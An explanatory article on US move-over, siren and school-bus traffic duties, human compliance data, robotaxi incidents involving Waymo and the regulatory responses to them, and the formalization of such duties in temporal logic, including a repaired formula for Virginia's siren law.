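# Conditional Traffic Duties, Formalized Law and Learned Driving Policies

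## Traffic duties that apply only in certain situations, and cars that learn to drive

A conditional traffic duty is a legal obligation that binds a driver only while a stated situation holds. For example, a driver in the right-hand lane of a four-lane US highway can normally stay there at the speed limit. But when approaching a patrol car stopped on the shoulder with its lights flashing, the driver must move into a lane that is not next to it or, if that would be unsafe, slow down. Some states require both. All 50 states and Washington, DC, have a "move-over" law like this. South Carolina passed the first in 1996, after a vehicle struck a paramedic at a crash, according to *Move Over for All Flashing Lights* (2025), a handout from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency.

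Getting an automated car to follow such a rule is hard, and engineers have two quite different approaches. They can write the duty in formal logic, precisely enough for a program to check a recorded drive against it. Or they can train the driving program on data, expecting it to learn the duty along with everything else about driving. Some researchers try to combine the two by using the written rule to test and correct the trained program. To do this, they need to specify the trigger (the facts that make the duty apply), the response (what the driver must then do) and the release (the event that ends the duty).

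### Four duties that are easy to confuse

The first case, the Code of Virginia's *§ 46.2-861.1. Drivers to yield right-of-way or reduce speed*, applies when a stationary vehicle is showing flashing blue, red or amber lights. On a highway of at least four lanes, two of them in the driver's direction, the driver must change into a lane not adjacent to that vehicle if this is reasonable, and must otherwise keep to a safe speed. The statute does not require the driver to stop, and it does not apply in highway work zones.

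When an emergency vehicle approaches with siren and flashing lights, the Code of Virginia's *§ 46.2-829* requires every other driver to move to the nearest edge of the roadway, clear of any intersection, and stay there until it has passed. In FindLaw's copy of the statute, Colorado's equivalent duty applies when the vehicle uses audible *or* visual signals. An ambulance running with lights but no siren therefore triggers the duty in Colorado but, at least on the wording, not in Virginia.

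The Code of Virginia's *§ 46.2-859. Passing a stopped school bus* requires drivers, whichever way they are heading, to stop for a school bus that is taking on or letting off children, and to remain stopped until everyone is clear of the road and the bus is moving again. Drivers are exempt if they are on the far side of a barrier or an unpaved median, or if an officer or a uniformed crossing guard directs them past a bus beside a school. The duty depends on why the bus has stopped, and its warning lights are only evidence of this, so Virginia DMV, the state's licensing agency, instructs motorists to stop for a loading bus even when the lights and stop sign are off.

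The duty to keep out of an incident scene depends on where the vehicle is. California's *Vehicle Code section 21707* bars ordinary vehicles from the block where a fire department is dealing with an emergency or, if the nearest intersection is more than 300 feet away, from the area within 300 feet. The ban ends when the fire official in charge indicates that the emergency is over, which a driver may have no way of observing from the road. The state's freeway rule, *Vehicle Code section 21706.5*, is milder. It forbids unsafe driving, meaning driving that breaks some other traffic rule, in the 500 feet around a stationary emergency vehicle with its lights on, in the direction of travel.

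One ambulance can trigger several of these duties within a couple of minutes. When it approaches from behind with its siren on, the driver must pull over and stop. Once it passes, the driver may go, but in Virginia must stay at least 500 feet behind it, under the Code of Virginia's *§ 46.2-921. Following or parking near fire apparatus*. If the ambulance is then standing on the shoulder half a mile ahead with its lights flashing, the same driver must change lanes and keep moving. The Code of Virginia's *§ 46.2-890. Stopping in vicinity of fire or emergency* forbids stopping near an accident where it would create a hazard or get in the rescuers' way. A driving program whose only rule was to stop for emergency lights would handle the first encounter correctly but not the last. Robotaxis have made mistakes both at emergency scenes and at stopped school buses.

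### The same duty in different states

Move-over laws share a general idea, but their requirements vary by state. Benedick, De Leonardis and colleagues (2025) compared the laws of all 50 states and DC as they stood in late 2023 in *Slow Down, Move Over Laws*, written for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity. In 36 states, a driver who changes lanes need not slow down. In 13, the driver must slow down whether or not they change lanes. New York and DC require a lane change if possible and otherwise only "due care". Of the 49 states that require slowing, 13 set a numerical requirement.

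Michigan is one of those, under the Michigan Vehicle Code's *257.653a Stationary emergency vehicle giving visual signal*. Set beside Virginia and Colorado, it looks like this:

| | Virginia | Michigan | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicles covered | Vehicles with flashing warning lights; any vehicle with hazard flashers, caution signs or lit flares | Authorized vehicles with flashing lights | Emergency, tow and utility vehicles with flashing lights; any motor vehicle with hazard lights |
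| Next lane free | Change lanes, with caution | Change lanes and drive at least 10 mph below the limit | Change lanes, with due care |
| Next lane blocked | Safe speed for conditions | At least 10 mph below the limit | Safe speed, presumed to be 20 mph below limits of 45 mph or more, and 25 mph or less under lower limits |

If the limit is 65 mph and the next lane is full, a Michigan driver must slow to 55 mph, Colorado law presumes 45 mph to be safe, and Virginia law specifies no reduced speed. If the next lane is empty, only Michigan law still specifies one.

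Under Colorado's statute, the 20 mph reduction is a presumption that fails if the speed is unsafe for the conditions. The Colorado Department of Transportation's public web page, *Colorado’s “Slow Down, Move Over” Law*, gives an unconditional instruction to slow by at least 20 mph. An engineer who worked from the web page would formalize a slightly different duty from the one in the statute.

The list of protected vehicles also varies by state, and it keeps growing. Michigan's duty does not cover a police car with its lights off or a family car with a flat tire and its hazard lights on, according to the State of Michigan's *Move Over*. An act of the Colorado General Assembly (2023) added such family cars to Colorado's list. NHTSA counted 19 states plus DC that covered every vehicle with flashing or hazard lights by June 2025. Benedick and colleagues found that the number of states covering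 all stopped or disabled vehicles rose from 19 in 2023 to 28 by August 2025, but that DC protected only first responders. NCSL (2023), the association of US state legislatures, also reported that DC's law left out tow trucks. NHTSA's figure looks like an old count, though the two counts may also be based on different definitions.

More states have since expanded their move-over laws. Gallinaro (2026) reported in August that Louisiana's law, which used to apply to emergency vehicles, now covers any vehicle on the shoulder, including motorcycles (*Louisiana “Move Over” law expanded to now include all vehicles on shoulders*). In December, the Massachusetts radio station WHMP reported that the governor had signed an extension to utility trucks and disabled vehicles with flashing lights, and that the fine for a first violation had doubled to $200 (*The fine for a first violation of Massachusetts’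 Move Over Law*, 2026). A rule encoded correctly in 2023 would now be wrong in many places.

### How well human drivers comply

Passing vehicles struck and killed 46 emergency responders at US roadside incidents in 2024. Benedick and colleagues list them as 26 police officers, 12 tow truck operators, 4 workers on state safety patrols, 3 fire or ambulance staff and 1 road service technician.

The same team ran video from highway cameras in 13 states through tracking software. For each vehicle in the lane next to the incident, the software recorded whether it moved at least partly into the next lane over and whether it lost 20% or more of its speed. The final sample was 12,365 vehicles in 169 recordings. Of these, 55% moved over without slowing, 4% slowed without moving over, 5% did both and 36% did neither. Only 17% lost 10% or more of their speed. Drivers responded less often to tow trucks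 and road patrols (58% moved over, slowed or did both) than to police (66%). In focus groups, by contrast, 83% to 89% of participants, depending on the state, had said they move over.

Because the software left out vehicles that were never in the adjacent lane, these figures come close to compliance when triggered, the share of applicable cases in which drivers kept a rule. They don't match it exactly because the 64% counts drivers who responded in any way, and whether a response was lawful depends on the state. Compliance was 93% in California and 1% in Michigan, each based on just four recordings. More than half of the Michigan drivers had moved over, which would have been enough in most states.

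That 1% is probably too low. The software compared each vehicle with its own earlier speed, while Michigan's statute compares it with the posted limit. A driver already doing 60 in a 70 mph zone could comply fully by changing lanes without braking and still be counted as a violator. The 20% threshold is also stricter than the statute at highway speeds (20% of 70 is 14 mph, and Michigan requires 10). The data for states where either action suffices are also incomplete, because the team did not judge whether drivers who stayed in their lane had room to leave it. Benedick and colleagues warn against inferring state or national rates from the sample, nearly all of which they filmed in daylight. Still, a third of drivers did nothing measurable, which falls far short of what the law requires in any state.

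### Driving policies learned from data

A learned policy is a program, usually a large neural network, trained on data to map observations (camera images, the car's own speed) to actions (steering and braking, or a planned path for the next few seconds). Unlike a driving program that engineers wrote by hand, it has no lines of code for dealing with patrol cars that one can look up.

The simplest training method is imitation. Engineers record people driving, and at each moment $t$ they have an observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$ that the human took. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the total error

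$$\sum_t \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_t),\, a_t\big)$$

as small as possible, where $\pi_\theta(o_t)$ is the action the policy would have chosen and $\ell$ is a penalty for differing from the human. The human driver is the standard here, lapses included. If the recordings resemble the traffic in the AAA study, over a third of the demonstrations that bear on the move-over duty show a driver ignoring it.

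Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrations with a score. The policy drives, normally in a simulator, gaining points for progress and losing them for collisions. Training makes the actions that led to high totals more likely. This can produce good maneuvers that no human demonstrated, but the policy gets no signal about move-over law unless someone adds patrol cars to the simulator and a term for them to the score.

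Engineers build a vision-language-action model (VLA) by taking a network already trained on a huge collection of images and text and training it further to output driving actions. This approach is attractive for rare duties because the model has very likely processed pictures of ambulances and descriptions of move-over laws before it controls a car. Only testing can show whether the model applies that knowledge when driving.

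In an open-loop test, the policy proposes an action at each moment of a recorded drive, and a program compares it with what the human did. The proposals don't affect the recording. In a closed-loop test, run in a simulator or on a road, the car's actions change what happens next. Suppose the policy starts its lane change two seconds late. An open-loop test registers this as a small deviation from the human's path, but in a closed-loop test the gap in the next lane may have closed by then, leaving the car beside the patrol car at full speed and unable to change lanes.

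Rare situations are a problem for all of these methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car passes one stopped emergency vehicle in ten hours of driving and that the encounter lasts 15 seconds. Then only about 0.04% of the recording is relevant to the duty, and a policy that ignored patrol cars would have almost the same average error as one that responded to them correctly. That 0.04% also has to cover day and night, wet and dry conditions, police cars and tow trucks, and free and blocked lanes. Benedick and colleagues searched for such scenes for a year and ended up with 18 vehicles passing a lone ambulance crew and no footage of a lone fire truck, partly because they excluded scenes where responders had blocked several lanes. Engineers can repeat the rare clips more often in training or create artificial ones, but they have to know which situations to look for.

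### Predicates, traces and three operators

To check a policy against a duty, a program needs the drive in a form that logic can handle. The building block is the predicate, also called an atomic proposition: a statement about the scene that is either true or false at a given moment. A trace is the record of which predicates were true when. Here is a short one for the opening case:

| Seconds | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
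|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol car ahead with lights on | false | true | true | true | false |
| Car is in the lane next to the shoulder | true | true | true | false | false |
| Next lane is free | true | false | true | true | true |

The patrol car came into view at second 4, when the next lane was full. A gap had opened by second 8, and by second 12 the driver had moved into it. The trace doesn't show whether the driver slowed down while waiting, because it includes only the predicates someone chose to record, and none of them is for speed.

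Temporal logic, a family of formal languages for order and time, adds operators that link the moments of a trace. Three of them do most of the work:

- *Always*: the statement holds at every moment from now on. "The seat belt stays on for the whole trip."
- *Eventually*: the statement holds now or at some later moment. "We will stop for gas somewhere before Denver."
- *Until*: one statement holds at every moment before another becomes true. "Keep stirring until the sauce thickens."

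The standard form of *until* also requires the second thing to happen. If the sauce never thickens, the sentence is false, no matter how long the cook stirs.

Virginia's statutes on sirens and school buses already contain this last operator, more or less word for word. The driver must remain stopped until the ambulance has passed, or until the children are clear and the bus is moving. The state's move-over statute has no "until". It applies to a driver "upon approaching" the stationary vehicle, so whoever formalizes it has to decide when the approach ends.

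## What robotaxis have done at emergency scenes and stopped school buses

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. The agency had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to recognize and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) called this a "functional insufficiency", a term safety engineers use when a system has no broken parts but doesn't perform well enough in some situations.

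Morrison added that emergency scenes are not rare or extreme "edge cases". A single car encounters them fairly rarely, but Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that mileage, an event that one driver encounters once a month happens somewhere in the fleet every day.

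The letter contains no company names, dates or places. A Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), describes a few cases. Local media reported that in late May a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building. Other videos reportedly show Waymos blocking an ambulance and driving through an active police scene. Waymo did not immediately comment. The Next Web's reporter concluded in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* that the letter's details point toward Waymo, which has the largest US fleet.

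### Waymo's school bus violations

The school bus record is much fuller. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo with no safety operator came out of a side street in Atlanta toward the right side of a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the students getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 and, given Waymo's mileage, thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

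Waymo gave its explanation in December, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the car from obstructing "priority vehicles", including city buses and school buses. A software release that reached most cars in mid-September changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path. The features were older than the release and had not caused this problem before it. Waymo did not disclose whether the features or the prediction method were learned from data or written by hand, so the case is only indirect evidence about learned policies.

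Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and installed an update on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. When the company filed the recall on December 10, all 3,067 vehicles it covered already had the update. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The Austin school district in Texas, whose buses carry cameras, kept its own count of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. It had recorded 19 cases by November 20, when it asked Waymo to stop driving between 5:20 and 9:30 a.m. and between 3 and 7 p.m., Community Impact (2025) reported. Five were in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Those five don't prove that the update failed, because some cars didn't get it until November 17. On November 24, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's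 defects office, sent Waymo an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asking whether it would stop driving during those hours and whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed a recall but kept its cars running, Good Morning America reported.

The illegal passes continued, and by mid-January the district's total was 24, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026), or 23, according to Education Week (2026).

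The best documented incident took place at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but has no enforcement powers, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo, heading the opposite way on an undivided street, was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote-assistance agent, a person who advises the car from a distance. Another car went by. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, followed by one more car.

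This differs from the fault for which Waymo had issued a recall. According to the NTSB, the car left after a person gave it a wrong answer, and an update to the priority-vehicle features would not have changed that answer. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on December 3, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to describe the role of its remote staff and the criteria they used for letting a car proceed.

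The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is overstated. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 Waymos. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the software update, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software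 Fix* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny.

Austin's figures give a rough idea of that total. At least 14 of its passings came before the update was complete. If NHTSA counted all of those, and a majority of its total came after the update, there were at least 15 more, or 29 in all. Yet Austin's published total rose by only about five after November 20, and Atlanta's schools reported six passings in all, so the public counts probably miss some. (Press coverage in November 2026 still gave Austin's year-old total of 19.) NHTSA's definition may also be wider than the Texas offense. Its request to Waymo covered any passing of a bus that was preparing to load or finishing, while the Texas statute, as the NTSB summarizes it, concerns buses displaying stop signals.

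### Waymo's replies and its safety record

Waymo responded to the new query by saying that it had made significant improvements and had received no school bus citations since March. According to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, it also told reporters that it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed a discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time. The lack of citations is weaker evidence than it seems, because schools are closed for much of the summer and the first passing that Waymo traced to the recalled fault never led to a citation.

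In Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), the company also cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident that its cars are safer than people around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Human drivers set a low standard. Austin's district reported thousands of stop-arm violations in the same school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on January 12 were passenger cars with human drivers.

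But the crash figure doesn't measure compliance, because a car can illegally pass every stopped bus it meets without hitting anyone. The raw violation counts don't allow a fair comparison either, because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos. A fair comparison needs compliance when triggered, meaning how often Waymos and human drivers stop for the buses they are required to stop for. NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped buses its cars had encountered. In the recall report, Waymo said its safety board had reviewed how often humans pass buses illegally, but it gave no rate for humans or for its own cars.

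### What failed in each case

A driving system can fail to recognize that a duty applies, recognize the situation but respond wrongly, or stop correctly and then block emergency responders. Each failure needs a different fix, but the public record often lacks the detail needed to tell which one occurred.

| Incident | What failed | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Passings caused by the recalled fault, September to November 2025 | Response: the car yielded to the bus, then drove on to avoid blocking it | How many of Austin's 19 had this cause |
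| Atlanta, September 22, 2025 | Probably response, since the car stopped first | Whether the recalled fault was the cause |
| Austin, January 12, 2026 | Recognition: the remote agent wrongly denied that the signals were active | Why the software needed to ask |
| Other passings after the update | Unknown | The cause, which NHTSA's query is meant to find |
| Dallas fire route, May 2026 | The car did not clear the way | Whether the software had detected the fire trucks |
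| Cars entering emergency scenes | Unknown | Whether the software missed the scene or misjudged it |

The January case does not fit its row well. The car stopped, so its software must have treated a school bus with active signals as at least possible. Recognition failed only when a person wrongly decided there wasn't one.

Morrison's phrase "failed to recognize and respond" could mean that a car's cameras missed a flare, or that the car detected the flare but had no suitable rule for it. Cameras do miss emergency lights, sometimes because of the flashing itself. The two faults look the same to a bystander, and distinguishing them requires the car's internal records. For the bus incidents, NHTSA demanded that Waymo provide video alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users, with an explanation of each decision that led to a potential violation. No comparable records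 are public for the emergency scenes in Morrison's letter.

### New rules in California and Texas

In August 2023, cars run by Cruise, another robotaxi company, blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections in California, and one collided with a fire truck. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had no tool except suspending or revoking the company's permit, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, so it arranged for Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

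The state now has milder tools, which the California DMV announced in April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Since July 1, 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to its manufacturer, which must respond within 72 hours, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. The law sets no specific fine for companies that accumulate notices, as Fox 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* pointed out. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman argued that this might not matter much, because a ticket of several hundred dollars means little to a big company and counting violations might be enough. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, speeds, locations and operation in bad weather, and companies must answer first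 responders' calls within 30 seconds.

California now also lets an emergency official keep driverless cars out of an incident scene by sending the manufacturer an electronic message that marks out an area. Within two minutes, the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. The message must state how long the restriction will last, and the official may extend it, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute. The message therefore specifies when the duty to keep out starts and ends, which a driver under the older rule for fire scenes has to work out from what is happening on the road.

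That should help when a car fails to recognize an emergency scene, but only after someone has sent the message, and the first cars may reach a fire well before then. The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, so a manufacturer has not necessarily breached it if a car receives the instruction promptly and then gets stuck behind a hose line.

The state turned to penalties to deal with stuck cars. Conklin (2026), writing for an association of California cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, said companies had no duty to send help to the scene when their vehicles caused an obstruction. According to Senator Cortese's office, in *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, Senate Bill 1246 proposed to guarantee responders an on-site contact, let them have a car disabled on request, and penalize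 companies whose cars block an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded that AV companies opposed the bill. On October 3, Moon (2026), in *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders*, reported a new state rule with the same 30-minute threshold. Thirty minutes is a long time in an emergency, and a robotaxi that held up an ambulance for ten minutes would not reach the threshold.

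Texas also tightened its rules after robotaxis blocked first responders there. The 2026 rules require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). These requirements apply mostly to the company and do not specify what a car must do when it meets a fire truck.

Federal standards may eventually address that. NHTSA has begun developing performance standards for automated vehicles, according to *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the release that accompanied Morrison's letter. The Vehicle Safety Act requires such standards to be objective. The letter's demand that cars "appropriately respond" to emergency scenes would be too vague, so the agency will have to define a correct response in terms that a test can measure.

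## How to write a conditional duty in temporal logic

Before a program can judge whether a car responded correctly to a siren, someone has to turn the duty into a formula. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, begin by splitting a traffic rule into a premise (when the rule applies) and a conclusion (what the driver must then do). They look for exceptions and add them to the premise in negated form. German drivers must keep right, for example, except in dense traffic on a road with several lanes, so the premise becomes "unless traffic is dense and there are several lanes". Every rule ends up with the same shape:

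$$\text{always}\,(\text{premise} \rightarrow \text{conclusion})$$

For a conditional duty, the premise contains the trigger and the exceptions. The conclusion usually needs splitting further, because the driver has to respond by some deadline and then keep responding until a release. That makes five parts:

| | Virginia: approaching siren | Michigan: stopped emergency vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Emergency vehicle approaches with siren and flashing lights | Driver approaches and passes a stationary authorized vehicle with flashing lights |
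| Response | Stop at the nearest edge of the roadway, clear of intersections | Drive at least 10 mph below the limit and, if possible, move a lane away |
| Deadline | "As quickly as traffic and other highway conditions permit" | Not stated |
| Release | The emergency vehicle has passed | Not stated |
| Exception | A law-enforcement officer directs otherwise | A police officer directs otherwise; the vehicle is across the median of a divided highway |

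In Michigan, the driver presumably has to finish moving over and slowing down before reaching the patrol car, and may speed up again after passing it. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues state such details in an ordinary sentence before writing any logic, so that lawyers can check them.

### The siren formula, symbol by symbol

Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, printed a formula for Virginia's siren law, which their system generated from the statute using language models. With one predicate name shortened, it is:

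$$\mathcal{G}\Big((\varphi_1 \land \neg\,\text{officer}) \rightarrow \mathcal{F}\big(\varphi_2 \land ((\varphi_2\ \mathcal{U}\ \varphi_3) \lor \mathcal{G}\,\varphi_2)\big)\Big)$$

$\mathcal{G}$, $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{U}$ stand for always, eventually and until. The other symbols are $\land$ (and), $\lor$ (or), $\neg$ (not) and $\rightarrow$ (if … then). "Officer" means that an officer is directing traffic. Each $\varphi$ abbreviates several predicates:

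- $\varphi_1$, the trigger: the other vehicle is an emergency vehicle, its lights and siren are on, and it is approaching.
- $\varphi_2$, the response: the car has stopped, is not at a junction, and is on the shoulder or in the rightmost lane.
- $\varphi_3$, the release: $\varphi_1$ is no longer true, or an officer is directing traffic.

The outer $\mathcal{G}$ applies the rest of the formula to every moment of the trace. If an ambulance approaches for 20 seconds, the "if" part is true throughout that time, so the "then" part must be too.

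The "then" part starts with $\mathcal{F}$, so everything in the bracket that follows must be true at some moment, now or later. At that moment the car must be standing at the edge ($\varphi_2$), and it must stay there until the release ($\varphi_2\ \mathcal{U}\ \varphi_3$) or, if no release comes, until the trace ends ($\mathcal{G}\,\varphi_2$). Logicians call this combination "weak until". An ordinary "until" would be false if the trace ended while the ambulance was still on its way, even if the driver was waiting at the curb as required.

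The separate $\varphi_2$ at the front of the bracket is necessary because $\varphi_2\ \mathcal{U}\ \varphi_3$ is true at any moment when $\varphi_3$ is already true, whether or not the car has stopped. Without the extra $\varphi_2$, the ambulance could satisfy the formula just by driving past.

Some of the predicates fit the statute only loosely. The Code of Virginia's *Approach of law-enforcement or fire-fighting vehicles, rescue vehicles, or ambulances* (§ 46.2-829) requires drivers to move to the *nearest* edge, which may be the left curb on a one-way street. The formula has no predicate for the left curb, and it accepts a car stopped in the middle of the right lane. It also omits air horns and exhaust whistles, which the statute covers. The statutory duty lasts until the emergency vehicle has passed, whereas $\varphi_3$ becomes true as soon as the crew switches off the siren.

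### The missing deadline

The formula has a bigger problem than its predicates. Suppose that, with no officer present, an ambulance approaches from second 0 and passes at second 20, and the driver ignores it and keeps going. At second 600, still with no officer present, the driver pulls up at the curb to buy a coffee.

| Second | 0 | 10 | 20 | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger $\varphi_1$ | true | true | false | false | false |
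| Response $\varphi_2$ | false | false | false | false | true |
| Release $\varphi_3$ | false | false | true | true | true |

The trigger is true at second 0, so the bracketed expression after $\mathcal{F}$ must be true at that moment or later. It is true at second 600, during the coffee stop, because the car is standing at the edge and $\varphi_2\ \mathcal{U}\ \varphi_3$ is true, the release having happened long ago. The same stop satisfies the requirement for seconds 1 to 19. From second 20 on, the trigger is false, so there is nothing to satisfy. The formula therefore accepts the trace, although the driver broke the law.

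Saha and colleagues explain that $\mathcal{F}$ encodes the words "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit". But $\mathcal{F}$ sets no deadline, and nothing else in the formula requires the stop to come before the release. The verdict also depends on the length of the recording. The same driver would have failed if it had ended at second 599. Most drives eventually include a stop at the right-hand side, so a monitor using this formula on long recordings would catch few violators. The team's evaluation could not have revealed this because, for each law, human raters judged only one trace that violates the formula and none that satisfied it.

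*A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (Aiba, Waga and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem with any rule of the form "every request eventually gets a response": a single response settles all the requests before it. If a second ambulance arrives at second 60 and the driver stops for that one, the stop also counts as a response to the first. The paper distinguishes six versions of the pattern, depending on whether requests may pile up, whether one response settles them all, and whether responses may come without a request. A vending machine that must give one drink per coin needs a version that counts, which ordinary temporal logic cannot express. The ambulance rule doesn't need to count, since one long stop is the right response to two ambulances in convoy, but it does need to require that the stop happen at the right time.

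The formula is too strict when the duty to stop should lapse before the driver can reach the curb. Suppose the ambulance turns into a side street at second 3. The trigger was true at seconds 0 to 2, so a driver who never stops still violates the formula. The same happens if an officer appears at second 3 and waves the driver on. Saha and colleagues write that the obligation defers to an officer who is directing traffic before or during the stop, but under the formula, an officer who arrives between the trigger and the stop cannot cancel it.

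A deadline fixes most of this. Writing $\mathcal{W}$ for weak until, and choosing ten seconds as the limit, the repaired formula is:

$$\mathcal{G}\Big((\varphi_1 \land \neg\,\text{officer}) \rightarrow \mathcal{F}_{[0,10]}\,(\varphi_2\ \mathcal{W}\ \varphi_3)\Big)$$

The subscript means "at some moment within the next ten seconds". The extra $\varphi_2$ has gone, so that a release within those ten seconds discharges the duty even if the car never stopped. That takes care of the side street and the officer. (Removing it without adding the deadline would have been disastrous, because nearly every ambulance passes eventually.)

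In the coffee example, the window that opens at second 0 closes at second 10, when the car is still moving and the ambulance is still behind it. The trace therefore violates the repaired formula, whatever happens at second 600. A driver who stops at second 8 and waits until second 20 satisfies the formula, but one who stops at second 5 and sets off again at second 12 does not.

The statute gives no time limit, so the ten seconds are invented. A shorter limit would count drivers stuck in heavy traffic as violating the duty, and a longer one would excuse drivers who dawdle. Even with ten seconds, the formula requires nothing if the ambulance gets past in nine. An engineer could instead start counting when the edge of the road becomes reachable, but that needs another predicate and a definition of "reachable".

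### Logics with clocks and measurements

The subscript also means that the formula is not in linear temporal logic, the basic language that Saha and colleagues use. Linear temporal logic can express the order of events but cannot directly state how many seconds separate them. For this reason, *TR2MTL* (2024), which describes a tool for formalizing traffic rules, classes it as unsuitable for durations. Metric temporal logic adds time intervals to the operators, as in $\mathcal{F}_{[0,10]}$.

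Signal temporal logic has the same intervals but builds its predicates from measured quantities, such as speed and distance. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, use it to write a stop-sign rule:

$$\mathcal{G}\big(\text{stop sign detected} \rightarrow \mathcal{F}_{[0,T]}\,(v = 0)\big)$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed and $T$ the time allowed for stopping. The formula has the same structure as the repaired siren duty, without the release and the exception. A speed sensor rarely reads exactly zero, so Maierhofer and colleagues count a car as stationary if its speed is within 0.01 meters per second of zero.

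A recording can end before a deadline passes. If the trace stops five seconds after the siren starts, the driver has neither met the ten-second deadline nor missed it. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, note that there are "weak" and "strong" conventions for incomplete recordings. A weak reading treats the duty as met and a strong one does not, so two monitors with the same formula can give different verdicts on the same drive.

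### Michigan's move-over rule

Under the Michigan Vehicle Code's *Stationary emergency vehicle giving visual signal*, two vehicle widths of clearance will do instead of a lane, and a driver may stay put only if weather, road conditions or traffic alongside make moving over impossible. Five predicates are enough for a first attempt:

- *near*: a stationary authorized vehicle with flashing lights is beside the car or less than 200 feet ahead of it. (The 200 feet are another invention.)
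- *exempt*: a police officer has directed otherwise, or the vehicle is across the median of a divided highway.
- *slow*: the car is at least 10 mph below the limit.
- *apart*: the car is at least one lane or two vehicle widths away.
- *blocked*: moving over is impossible, for instance because there is only one lane in this direction.

$$\mathcal{G}\big((\text{near} \land \neg\,\text{exempt}) \rightarrow (\text{slow} \land (\text{apart} \lor \text{blocked}))\big)$$

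This formula has no $\mathcal{F}$ because the deadline is a location on the road. The driver can slow down and change lanes at any time, as long as both are done by the 200-foot mark. The formula also needs no operator to end the duty, since *near* becomes false once the car has passed.

Two drivers are on a road with a 55 mph limit, so *slow* means 45 mph or less. Both start in the lane next to the shoulder, and the lane beside it stays free.

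| Second | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Near* (both drivers) | false | false | true | true | false |
| Driver A: speed in mph | 55 | 50 | 43 | 42 | 50 |
| Driver A: *apart* | false | true | true | true | true |
| Driver B: speed in mph | 55 | 54 | 52 | 51 | 55 |
| Driver B: *apart* | false | true | true | true | true |

Only seconds 4 and 6 matter. Driver A is slow enough and a lane away at both, so the formula accepts Driver A's trace. Driver B also moves over in time but never gets below 51 mph, so the formula rejects Driver B's trace at second 4. Driver B would have complied in Virginia, where a lane change is enough.

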